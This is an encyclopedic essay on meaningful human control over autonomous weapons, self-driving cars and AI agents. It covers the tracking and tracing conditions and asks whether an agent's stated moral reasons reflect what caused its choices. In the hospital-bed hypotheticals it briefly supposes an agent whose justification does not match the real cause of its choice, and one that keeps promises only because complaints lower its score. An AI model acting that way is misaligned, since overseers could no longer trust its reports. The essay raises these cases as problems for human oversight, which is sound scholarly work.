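# Meaningful human control and whether an AI agent's moral reasons can be understood

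## Control over AI agents and the question of their moral reasons

Meaningful human control is control over a system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase began in arguments about weapons. Philosophers have since applied it to self-driving cars and, more recently, to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps of their own instead of answering one question at a time. Most accounts require the system's behaviour to fit people's reasons and somebody to understand the system well enough to answer for it, so having a person near the controls is not enough. It is much less settled whether the system must also give reasons itself, in a form that a person could recognise as moral.

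### Origins in the debate on autonomous weapons

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The phrase dates from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said it was "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports a target to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought the second aircraft would also be legal if its control system had properly assessed what the laws of war require.

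Article 36 replied that a human being always sets some parameters of a mission, so requiring only that much control would rule nothing out. For control over an individual attack to be meaningful, the group wanted a human operator to start the attack by a positive action. It also wanted the people who assess and execute the attack to be accountable for the outcome and to have adequate information, including why any particular object was identified as a target.

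This reflected a disagreement about whether proportionality can be calculated. The laws of war forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The ministry treated this as a problem that would be hard for a machine to solve. Article 36 objected to the word "solve", because nobody can state the point at which harm becomes excessive and a commander has to make a moral judgement. Article 36 has elsewhere explained meaningful human control as requiring "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings" for each attack. On this view, people do the moral reasoning and the machine supplies facts. That division is harder to maintain once the machine itself chooses between courses of action that have moral reasons on both sides.

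In November 2013 Article 36 put its question to governments in the *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). The convention is a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, and its member states have discussed autonomous weapons ever since. Many of them welcomed the new phrase "meaningful human control" at a meeting in May 2014, though UNIDIR pointed out that it left much open. Some took control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision. Others thought good design and reliable functioning could be enough, without a person approving each target.

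The talks have not closed that gap. States held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and includes the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The July 2026 draft also included requirements for traceability and explainability, which ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep. Explainability there concerns how a weapon operates and functions, so a weapon could meet the requirement without offering anything that looks like a moral reason.

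The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey stated for the record, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. On 21 November, the convention's review conference agreed to two more years of work on an instrument and left open whether it will be binding. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus among 128 states, so a small minority was enough to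 prevent a commitment to binding rules. The Red Cross regretted the result and, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, reminded states that 163 of them had called for negotiations a month before.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose an armed drone selects its own targets and kills civilians by mistake. The commander who launched it did not choose those people and may have been unable to foresee that the drone would. The programmers never saw the battlefield. Blaming the drone is pointless, since it cannot answer for anything. People contributed to the deaths, but no one person seems to meet the conditions for blame. This problem is called the responsibility gap. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) cites the philosopher Andreas Matthias for it. A legislature cannot close the gap just by declaring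 someone responsible. Some kinds of liability need only a causal link between a person and a harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If the law convicts people who lacked these, the two philosophers argue, the convictions may be unfair and also hard to obtain. Meaningful human control is appealing because it tries to secure the conditions for responsibility in advance, while engineers and commanders can still influence them.

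### From weapons to cars, hiring and AI agents

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account of meaningful human control that also applied outside the military. One of their cases is the driver who died in 2016 when his car, in autonomous mode, misclassified a large white truck as a piece of sky. He was sitting in the car, so a human was literally "in the loop", but they argue that this is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button when a light goes on takes part in the process but lacks the information and options to steer it, and someone who misjudges what the system can do is not much better able to do so. They propose two conditions, tracking and tracing. Roughly, tracking concerns whether the system responds to human moral reasons, and tracing concerns whether a person is responsible for it.

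A recruiter who approves a software ranking of job applicants, with no idea why the software put one above another, is in much the same position as the button-presser. The EU's AI Act counts most such software as high-risk, and its Article 14 makes human oversight a safeguard for high-risk systems.

With AI agents, there may be no button for a human to press. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an agent that manages the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting her messages, drafting routine replies, declining minor requests and passing on what needs her attention. She loses the benefit of delegating if she approves each item, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she may discover too late that the agent has told a journalist about a student's unpublished results. Baum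 and colleagues propose that, before the agent starts, she set out rules, values and conditions for handing decisions back to her. Afterwards she would read the logs and the justifications the agent produced for its choices, and revise her instructions.

That second step relies heavily on the justifications. Baum and colleagues note that a manager who delegates to a person can ask whether he sees why something matters, and he can answer. They doubt that conversation serves the same purpose with an AI agent, because nothing guarantees that it will correct the agent's underlying dispositions. An agent built on a language model will produce an answer, probably a fluent one, but the manager needs to know whether that answer has anything to do with why the agent acted as it did. Stating this question precisely requires some distinctions that philosophers draw about reasons.

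### Kinds of reasons

Nora comes to work after three hours' sleep and snaps at a colleague for losing a file. The file is in her own drawer.

Her *motivating reason*, the consideration she acted on, was that he had lost the file. She would sincerely say so if asked, although she was wrong about the facts. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts for or against an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. There were two normative reasons not to snap at him: he had done nothing wrong, and a scolding in front of others would humiliate him. She thought of neither. Her lack of sleep is a *merely explanatory* reason. It helps to explain the outburst, as damp helps to explain why a door sticks, but it was not a consideration she acted on, and it does not justify her.

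A person who asks for "the reason" may get an answer that is correct as one sort of reason and false as another. "Because he lost the file" is a true account of Nora's motive but worthless as a justification. Conversely, someone may cite an excellent normative reason that did not motivate their action.

A moral reason holds regardless of what a person wants or stands to gain. Suppose Nora finds the file and wonders whether to apologise to her colleague. Her manager is watching, which gives her a prudential reason to apologise, but that reason would lapse if the manager left the room. She also has a moral reason, because she treated her colleague unjustly and now owes him something. Philosophers disagree about how to complete the definition. Utilitarians trace moral reasons back to people's welfare. Others think that promises, rights and fairness count in themselves, and some would add that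 a moral reason must be one that a person could offer as a justification to whoever loses out from the decision. On nearly all of these views, a promise to someone and a benefit to someone can each supply a moral reason, though the views differ about why.

### Expected utility

Many theories of rational decision and many designs for artificial agents describe a choice in another way, in terms of expected utility. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest sum.

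A courier, for instance, has to choose between two roads. On the motorway he has a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, which he values at 10, and a 10 per cent chance of sitting in a jam, which he values at 0. The motorway's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 9. The back road will certainly make him slightly late, which he values at 8, so he takes the motorway. If he would lose his job over a jam, he might value it at −20. The motorway's expected utility would then be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20), or 7, and he would take the back road.

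"Utility" in this sense is a number that can stand for anything somebody cares about in an outcome, including pleasure, money, a patient's recovery or a kept promise. Decision theorists also say that an agent maximises utility when it doesn't calculate the sum but its choices match the ones the sum would pick. The utilities of such an agent may not be stored anywhere inside it. An agent that does calculate chooses by comparing totals, 9 against 8, and nobody can tell from the 9 alone that it had to do with traffic.

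### The hospital-bed case

A hospital has put an AI agent in charge of allocating beds. One bed is left, and the hospital has promised it to patient A. Patient B also needs it and would benefit more. The agent keeps the bed for A. When the supervising doctor asks why, it says "because we promised".

The doctor is the agent's *overseer*, the person charged with supervising and correcting it. To decide whether to accept that sentence, she can first check the records, since the explanation fails if nobody promised A anything. If the records show a promise, she then has to ask whether it was a good enough reason, given what B loses. That is a question about normative reasons, and she or another doctor might reasonably answer it differently from the agent.

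Even if the doctor agrees with the decision, she does not know whether the promise had anything to do with it. The agent may never move a patient whose name is already on a bed, or it may have chosen A because A's record came first in the list. In either case, "because we promised" is a good normative reason for the choice but not what produced it, and a doctor who believes the explanation will expect the agent to honour the next promise, which it may not do. She could test the explanation by running the case again without the promise to see whether the bed goes to B.

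If the bed does go to B, she has learned that the promise made a difference, but not why. An agent might keep promises only because broken ones lead to complaints, and complaints lower its score. Such an agent would pass her test, but it would break a promise to a patient too ill to complain, which is where a doctor would most want the promise to hold. To rule that out, she would have to vary the likelihood of a complaint as well, or find some way to inspect how the agent reached its choice.

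She may not need the agent's reason, although all this assumes she does. If the agent reliably gives beds to the right patients, and she understands how it works and is ready to answer for it, she could explain the decision to B's family herself. People fly in aircraft whose autopilots give no reasons. But an autopilot does not choose between keeping a promise and protecting a patient's health, and an overseer who cannot find out what a decision was based on may be poorly placed to answer for it. Whether meaningful human control requires the system to give moral reasons is therefore a real question about control.

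One question about a system that maximises expected utility is whether it can give such reasons truthfully. Suppose the agent attached some value to keeping the promise and some to each patient's recovery, added everything up, and found the total for A higher. One could say that it kept the bed for A because of the promise, since the total would otherwise have favoured B. One could also say that it kept the bed for A because the total was higher, and that the promise was only one part of that total.

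Someone who thinks that control does not depend on the system's reasons can treat a false "because we promised" as a reporting fault that is worth fixing but does not reduce control over who gets the bed. If they instead think that control does depend on those reasons, and that an expected-utility maximiser cannot truthfully give them, they must conclude that no such agent is under meaningful human control, however well it allocates the beds.

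## The tracking and tracing conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took tracking and tracing from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, and adapted that theory to people who act through an autonomous system. Much of what remains unclear about the two conditions, including whether a system has to give reasons, comes from that adaptation.

### Guidance control

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes, such as genes, upbringing and brain chemistry. Incompatibilists think nobody can. Some of them conclude that people have a special power to escape such causes, and others that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Compatibilists think somebody can be responsible for an action with ordinary causes, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from this view. If responsibility depended on a power that only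 humans have, handing a decision to a machine might seem to end responsibility for it automatically. Compatibilists look instead at the process that leads to an action, which can include a machine.

The theory comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. This requires the process behind the action to respond to reasons. If there were a strong reason to act differently, the process would register it and lead to different behaviour, at least in a good range of situations. The process must also be the person's own.

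Suppose an agoraphobic woman sees somebody in trouble in the street. She knows she should help and could do so without serious risk, but her phobia keeps her indoors. She has an excuse because the phobia would keep her there almost regardless of the reasons for going out. Potent drugs, brain lesions and coercive threats can excuse people in the same way. Fischer and Ravizza test for this by imagining situations in which the person has other reasons to act. The person need not be able to bring those situations about, since they serve only to show how the process that actually led to the behaviour is disposed to respond.

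Ownership deals with a different kind of excuse, such as brainwashing. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons quite well, but the responses are not really hers. To own a way of deciding, a person must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this standard. He knows that the coin is random and that he chose to rely on it, so he cannot blame the coin for the result.

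### Tracking

To make reason-responsiveness precise enough for machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In their example, you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and leave the room to get a coffee. While you are gone, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving at match point, turn off the TV and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play resumes and he does win, so your belief was true and justified, but it was not knowledge.

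On Nozick's account, a person S knows a proposition P only if four things hold:

- P is true.
- S believes that P.
- If P were not true, S would not believe that P.
- If P were true, S would believe that P.

The last two are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. In the Wimbledon case, you fail the test because you would have believed that Federer won even if he had lost. Your belief was true, but it did not track the facts the way the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room.

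Machine-learning systems can fail in this way. Researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, and it sorted new pictures without a mistake. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, and the classifier was relying on the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track wolves, it would have had to tell them from huskies against all sorts of backgrounds. Its perfect record was no evidence that it could, because wolves and snow had appeared together in the pictures.

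The hospital-bed agent could have the same fault. If the hospital puts patients who were promised beds at the top of the list, an agent that simply favours the top of the list will keep every promise, and a year of correct allocations would not reveal the fault.

An autonomous weapon must track both the relevant facts and people's moral reasons for responding to them. It should register children at the target if they are there and not if they aren't. If the figures at the target were instead young men carrying explosives, a lawful attack might be possible, and the system's behaviour should change accordingly. A weapon that detected children perfectly and fired anyway would track the facts but not the moral reasons. The full condition is that a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and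 hardware lie between the people and the effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't expect systems to be perfectly reliable. Many systems work with probabilities, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. They suggest that a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They also apply the condition to the whole arrangement of people, machines and surroundings, so a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if the cyclists have a separate lane.

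The tracking condition also does not require the reasons to be good. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack that gains her a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon satisfies both conditions. It responds to her reasons, though they are wrong, and to the features of the battlefield that matter to her plan. She has deliberately committed a crime, and she is clearly to blame. On their view, meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

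The reasons a system tracks must be relevant and must belong to people, but those people can be designers, legislators or policymakers rather than the operator. People have to make a moral judgement about which reasons are relevant in a situation, so two people who accept the tracking condition could study the same weapon and disagree about whether it meets the condition.

### Tracing

Tracing is an older idea in the philosophy of responsibility. A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been unable to control the car at that moment, but he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving, so responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If somebody had slipped a drug into his tea, it would trace back to that person.

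Responsibility for what an autonomous system does may trace back to many people. Modern aircraft carry collision-avoidance systems that swerve away from other aircraft faster than a pilot could. Pilots normally defer to these systems but sometimes ought to override them, for instance when the other pilot has obviously overridden his. Van den Hoven had argued earlier that a pilot must check in advance, or have others check, whether his equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and then finds he cannot override the system, he may be responsible for the collision. Since he cannot inspect everything himself, responsibility may instead lie with an engineer or inspector who failed to do the job properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers are obliged not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

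The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold those effects against them.

The tracing condition requires one person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. For example, a weapon's programmers might know its limits very well but not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders might accept that those decisions are theirs, but have too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends any misuse, and together the two groups have the knowledge and sense of responsibility required, but no individual has both, so tracing fails and there is a responsibility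 gap.

A commander may need to know a lot to close such a gap. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. Making her responsible does not by itself give her this knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the claim that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough to keep any future weapon under control, though they agree with the claim's proponent that a human need not approve each attack.

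### Where understanding enters

Neither condition explicitly requires an explanation. Tracking means that the behaviour changes when the reasons change. A classifier could track wolves perfectly without mentioning ears or muzzles, and a hospital agent could likewise track promises without mentioning them.

Under the phrase "demonstrably and verifiably", an agent that covaried with all the right reasons would still not qualify unless somebody could show that it did. One can show this by testing the system on unusual cases, examining how it works inside, or getting an explanation from it and checking that explanation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say that any one of these is required. Testing works well once somebody has thought of the right variation. For example, testing with a husky in the snow is easy for someone who already suspects that the snow matters. The doctor would have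 to suspect the order of the records, the risk of a complaint, or something less obvious before she could test for it. She could learn what to test from a truthful explanation, so explanations are useful for verification but not indispensable.

Tracing requires a person to understand the system's capabilities and effects. If the doctor knows that the agent never moves a patient who already has a bed assigned, and knows what this means for patients like B, she arguably understands enough, even if she never asks the agent about a single decision. But the definition also refers to tracing the system's actions to a "proper moral understanding", which could mean that somebody must be able to say why the system acted as it did on a given occasion. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the framework deliberately leaves open whether it is enough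 to know how a system typically behaves or whether someone needs expert knowledge of its inner logic.

Santoni de Sio, one of the account's two originators, seems to favour the weaker reading. He wrote in 2024, in a passage that Kozlovski quotes, that algorithmic explainability is "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for addressing responsibility gaps. Anyone who thinks that meaningful human control requires a system to give reasons therefore needs an argument beyond the tracking and tracing conditions.

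### Proximal and distal reasons

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) use the example of a driver turning right to ask which of a person's reasons a system ought to track. The driver intends to leave the motorway because she wants to get home for an early night, which would help her do well at work the next day. All of these reasons explain the turn.

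One scale orders reasons by how closely they bear on behaviour. Proximal reasons are simple and usually close in time to the action, like the intention to brake. Distal reasons are more general and remote, and include a driver's plans and, further out, a society's values and norms. The scale combines the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intentions and plans with a model from traffic psychology that separates planning a trip, manoeuvring and working the controls. It also roughly shows who holds which reasons, since drivers mostly supply the proximal ones while governments express theirs through laws.

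The distinction changes the diagnosis of the 2016 crash in which a Tesla failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. Judged by proximal reasons alone, the driver had control, because the car would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also planned to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that plan. It missed the truck and also failed to detect that he was in no position to step in, so it did not gradually slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control. Better automation can increase control, because a car needs it to follow a plan reliably.

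The gap between the two kinds of reason can be harder to notice with AI agents. Baum and colleagues return to the agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot that was already full. Most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares a great deal about mentoring and would object to this pattern, but she would find nothing wrong with any single refusal.

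Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple algorithm to illustrate how a system could choose when proximal and distal reasons conflict. The system responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their stories, Lucy insists on driving herself home through dense fog. The car lets her until she is about to steer into a wreck she hasn't seen, then swerves, because her plan to get home safely is more distal than her intention to drive straight on. In the other story, John reaches the same wreck and would rather not stop. The car overrides him and pulls over, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

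The algorithm's answers in both stories are plausible partly because of how the stories are set up. Suppose the law contains no duty to rescue, and John, who had planned to be home by nine, sees the wreck and wants to stop and help. His wish to stop is proximal and his plan is distal, so under the algorithm the car should drive on. One could reply that the wish expresses a deeper value, which is more distal than the plan. But then someone has to work out which value lies behind which impulse, and a reason's position on the scale no longer does much to determine what the car should do. A reason's distance from an action is not the same as its moral importance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other algorithms could implement other policies, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

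### Reasons people have and reasons people act on

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that writers on meaningful human control treat intentions, plans and values as reasons in the same sense, when they are not. Some of these writers define a reason as anything that can motivate and explain behaviour. Veluwenkamp thinks designers need to know whether a system should track people's motivating reasons or their normative reasons, because the two can differ, as Nora's did when she snapped at her colleague. In more serious cases, a system that tracked the wrong kind of reason could cause harm.

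Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition should be about normative reasons because it gets its plausibility from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which is about normative reasons. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason: she wants the high and believes that the drug will provide it. People under hypnosis have motives too. If responding to motives were enough for control, both would be in control of what they do. They lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons they have for acting otherwise, such as the addict's reasons to quit and find a job.

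The argument is persuasive about the addict, but it fits less well with the commander who orders an unlawful attack. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, her weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to her own wrong reasons. The normative reasons were, on balance, against the attack, and the weapon could not respond to them. Veluwenkamp's reading can still give the right result if the commander counts as part of the system. She could have recognised the reasons against the attack and acted on them, and Fischer and Ravizza require only that capacity. But this solution requires a person at the point of decision. When an AI agent handles hundreds of decisions while its overseer is elsewhere, no person with that capacity is present, so the agent itself would have to respond to normative reasons.

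Kozlovski raises a different difficulty with the case of a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. The normative reasons are plainly against the trip, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. Kozlovski concludes that it can be wrong for a system to ignore motives. A defender of Veluwenkamp could answer that a person's authority over his own journeys is itself a weighty normative reason. That seems right, but it means a system that tracks normative reasons will often have to do what people want, even when what they want is foolish.

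### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

After arguing for normative reasons, Veluwenkamp finds a problem with them. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it refers back to the person who has it. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother, my reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, my reason is agent-neutral. Anyone who could produce that happiness has the same reason, and I would have equally strong reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, as do many other versions of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes.

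His argument has three premises. An account of meaningful human control should let us determine who is responsible when a system causes harm. The tracking condition plays an important part in determining this. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the condition cannot play that part. He concludes that the framework is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

To support the claim that the account is meant to help identify who is responsible, Veluwenkamp imagines defining a weapon as under control whenever it minimises casualties. That would be a worthy aim, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, the definition would not help determine who should answer for it. For the claim about tracking, he can cite Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who write that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps to determine who controls it. The hospital-bed case illustrates the remaining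 premise. B would benefit more from the bed, and if that is an agent-neutral reason, it is a reason for the doctor, the hospital's manager and the programmer alike. An agent that responds to it tracks the reasons of all three, so tracking does not single out any of them.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. The first is to deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but then the framework would depend on rejecting a large family of moral theories. The second is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then the framework would lose the support of the theories of individual responsibility. The third, which he finds the most plausible, is to give up the idea that tracking plays an important role in assigning responsibility and rely on tracing instead.

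Explaining responsibility without the tracking condition also loses little. In the example of the programmers and commanders, the gap comes entirely from a failure of tracing. The commander who orders the unlawful attack is culpable because she knew what the weapon would do and chose to use it, and we can establish this without deciding whose reasons the weapon tracked. Tracking would still serve to keep a system's behaviour morally acceptable.

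Baum and colleagues try to save the connection between tracking and responsibility by appealing to roles. The leader of a research group is also a supervisor of students and a member of an institution with confidentiality rules. These roles give her reasons that she did not invent and that other people may not have. Most of what she puts in her agent's instructions, which Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, comes from these roles. A confidentiality norm may ultimately rest on reasons that any moral person has, but it enters her agenda because she belongs to this institution, so the reasons in the agenda are agent-relative "by construction". An agent that tracks these reasons is therefore tracking her reasons, and she is the one responsible.

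A utilitarian can reply that a supervisor should look after her own students because things go better when supervisors do, and that the role only determines who is well placed to bring about the good result. Similarly, when a person visits his mother for the sake of the happiness it produces, his being her son may explain why the task falls to him, but the reason is still agent-neutral. Baum and colleagues have shown that the agenda belongs to someone, but if utilitarianism is true, they have not shown that the reasons in it are agent-relative.

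A further problem is that several people can hold the same role. Because of her job, the doctor who supervises the hospital-bed agent has a reason to honour the hospital's promises and a reason to help the patient who needs the bed most. The doctor on the night shift has the same job and the same reasons. If an allocation on Tuesday afternoon goes wrong, the rota determines which of them has to answer for it, and it would do so even if the agent had tracked nobody's reasons. Baum and colleagues' procedure after a harm supports this. They ask whether the person's agenda was adequate to her role, and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks required. Those are good questions, but the answers depend on her role and her conduct. In practice, their position seems close to the option that Veluwenkamp prefers.

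They explicitly accept that their reply is limited to cases where somebody holds a role and the system tracks the reasons that come with it. Some moral reasons don't depend on a role. Suppose a stranger writes to the research leader by mistake and says that he is trapped in a flooded house. Anyone who read the message would have a reason to call for help, whatever their job, and an agent that filed it under "unknown sender" would be failing badly. The research leader could add a line about emergencies to the agenda, and probably should, but the reason for it would not be specific to her role.

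### When the reasons leave the choice open

Kozlovski argues that even when a system has found the relevant reasons, they often do not favour one course of action. In these cases, which he calls reasons underdetermination, the reasons make neither option better than the other, but they do not make them equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they are hardly of exactly equal value. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the matter, and for most people it would not.

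Underdetermination arises when the options are good in very different ways and close enough overall that no comparison between them is clear. The lack of a common unit is not enough to cause it. There is no unit of justice, yet a policy of rejecting immigrants by name is clearly less just than a policy of fair quotas. Some philosophers attribute underdetermination to vagueness. On their view, "the better career" could have several legitimate precise meanings, and one can pick among them arbitrarily. Ruth Chang thinks instead that such options are "on a par", and that a person can commit to one of them and so create a new reason in its favour. Designers could fairly easily program a machine to pick a meaning arbitrarily, but commitment looks harder to delegate because, for Chang, it is how people shape their own lives.

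Kozlovski argues that existing proposals for tracking do not account for any of this. Normative reasons often leave a choice open. He suspects that the proximity scale depends on giving each reason a numerical value, which he thinks would be absurd in many cases. He imagines soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages. Officers have responded to mutinies with negotiation, punishment and executions, and an officer who has to respond must balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. No calculation would reveal the single best response. The objection about numerical values may be unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the relative position of reasons on the scale matters. But relative position does not help either when the conflicting reasons are about equally distal, as the duty to keep promises and the duty to heal the sick seem to be.

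Underdetermination makes the tracking condition less demanding. Suppose the promise to A and the greater benefit to B leave it open who should have the bed. An agent that keeps the bed for A and an agent that gives it to B can then both be tracking the reasons. The first agent need not change its choice if B's prospects improve slightly, but it must if B would die without the bed. Tracking rules out some allocations, but something else determines the choice among the rest. An agent could therefore pass every test for tracking even if a morally insignificant feature, such as the order of the records, determined which patient got the bed.

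Kozlovski discusses a system that recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B and cites a single factor, such as A's age. That factor may show that A was an acceptable choice, but it does not show why A should come before B, who had other factors in his favour. To justify the recommendation to B's family, the doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built into the system. Kozlovski thinks a single-factor explanation might be enough if the only question is whether the decision rested on a clearly bad reason, such as ethnicity. He also worries that an overseer who sees that either option would be reasonable may stop contesting the system's choices, and so gradually lose ownership of them. Some theorists want systems to make no recommendation in such cases, but a system like that would be of little use if such cases are common.

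Fischer and Ravizza's coin toss suggests a better answer, because a person who knowingly leaves a decision to a coin can still be held responsible for doing so. A hospital could decide that promises take priority whenever the medical reasons don't settle a case, and write this into the agent's instructions. The doctor could then truthfully tell B's family that the reasons did not settle the case and that the hospital has a policy for such cases, which it is prepared to defend. The tracing condition would be met because somebody chose the tie-breaker and understood its effects, but it would not be met if the tie-breaker were an accident of the software that nobody knew about.

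### Turning the conditions into design requirements

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build from directly. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues propose four properties a system should have, which are more concrete. The group, which includes van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, brought together engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers. They took the two conditions as given, collected ideas about how to satisfy them, and sorted the ideas into themes. The properties are therefore specialists' proposals and were not derived from experiments.

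The most developed idea is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Makers of automated vehicles already specify an operational design domain, the conditions, such as road types and weather, in which the automation is supposed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also specify the conditions in which a system morally ought to operate. Somebody can use a hammer as a weapon, for example, but ought to use it for nails. Kozlovski suggests that such a domain could handle the gambler's trip to the casino by specifying that the car should not assess its passengers' reasons for choosing a destination. For the hospital-bed agent, it might specify that the agent allocates beds in ordinary conditions and leaves the decision to a doctor when a patient's life depends on it.

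The other three properties concern the relation between the people and the AI:

- The people and the AI agents should have appropriate and mutually compatible representations.
- A person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
- There should be explicit links between what the AI agents do and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

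The requirement of proportion applies to one of the group's own scenarios, in which an automated car drives whole trips by itself, as its manufacturer advertises. The driver may take his hands off the wheel but must stay alert throughout, and the car does not monitor whether he does. If he is held fully responsible for a crash, he has much more responsibility than control. The group's other scenario is a hiring system that scores job applicants on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice in a video interview. The employer has authority over the outcome because it sets the pass mark, but it receives no explanation of how the system computes the scores, so it is poorly placed to answer for any particular rejection.

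These properties are easier to check than the original conditions, but they don't specify how compatible two representations have to be, or how much authority a given level of responsibility requires. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention that other researchers have developed ways to quantify some of the factors involved for automated vehicles. An auditor of the hospital-bed agent could confirm fairly quickly that a moral domain exists and that a named doctor can overrule the agent, but would need longer to establish that their representations are compatible. The doctor thinks of a promise as something the hospital owes to patient A. The agent's data may contain only a field that reads "assigned", with the same value whether someone gave A their word or a clerk filled in the form early. Then the agent cannot distinguish a promise from an administrative entry, and no test of its behaviour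 will show it responding to one and not the other.

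## Whether oversight requires an AI system to give its reasons

The doctor who oversees the hospital-bed agent might satisfy herself that it tracks the right reasons, and understand it well enough to answer for it, without reading an explanation from it. But Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argued in 2022 that a person who decides with the help of an opaque system is often not responsible for the decision unless she has access to the system's reasons. They had in mind systems that recommend and people who decide, so their argument may not apply to agents that act by themselves.

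### The responsibility argument

Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill a senior post. His company's software ranks the applicants and places April, a Black woman, too low to advance. Nobody knows that the software is biased against Black women.

The argument begins with the premise that somebody should be responsible for what happened to April, in the sense that she could fittingly blame them. One reason is that a manager who can expect blame has an incentive to be careful. The other is justice. Berta has suffered a natural disaster and has nobody to blame for it. If no one is responsible for April's rejection, then she is morally in the same position as Berta, although people built, bought and used the software that harmed April. The four philosophers think April should be able to resent what somebody did to her and call for sanctions, not only have someone who can state the reasons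 for her rejection and regret it. A critic might reply that the reasons and regret are enough.

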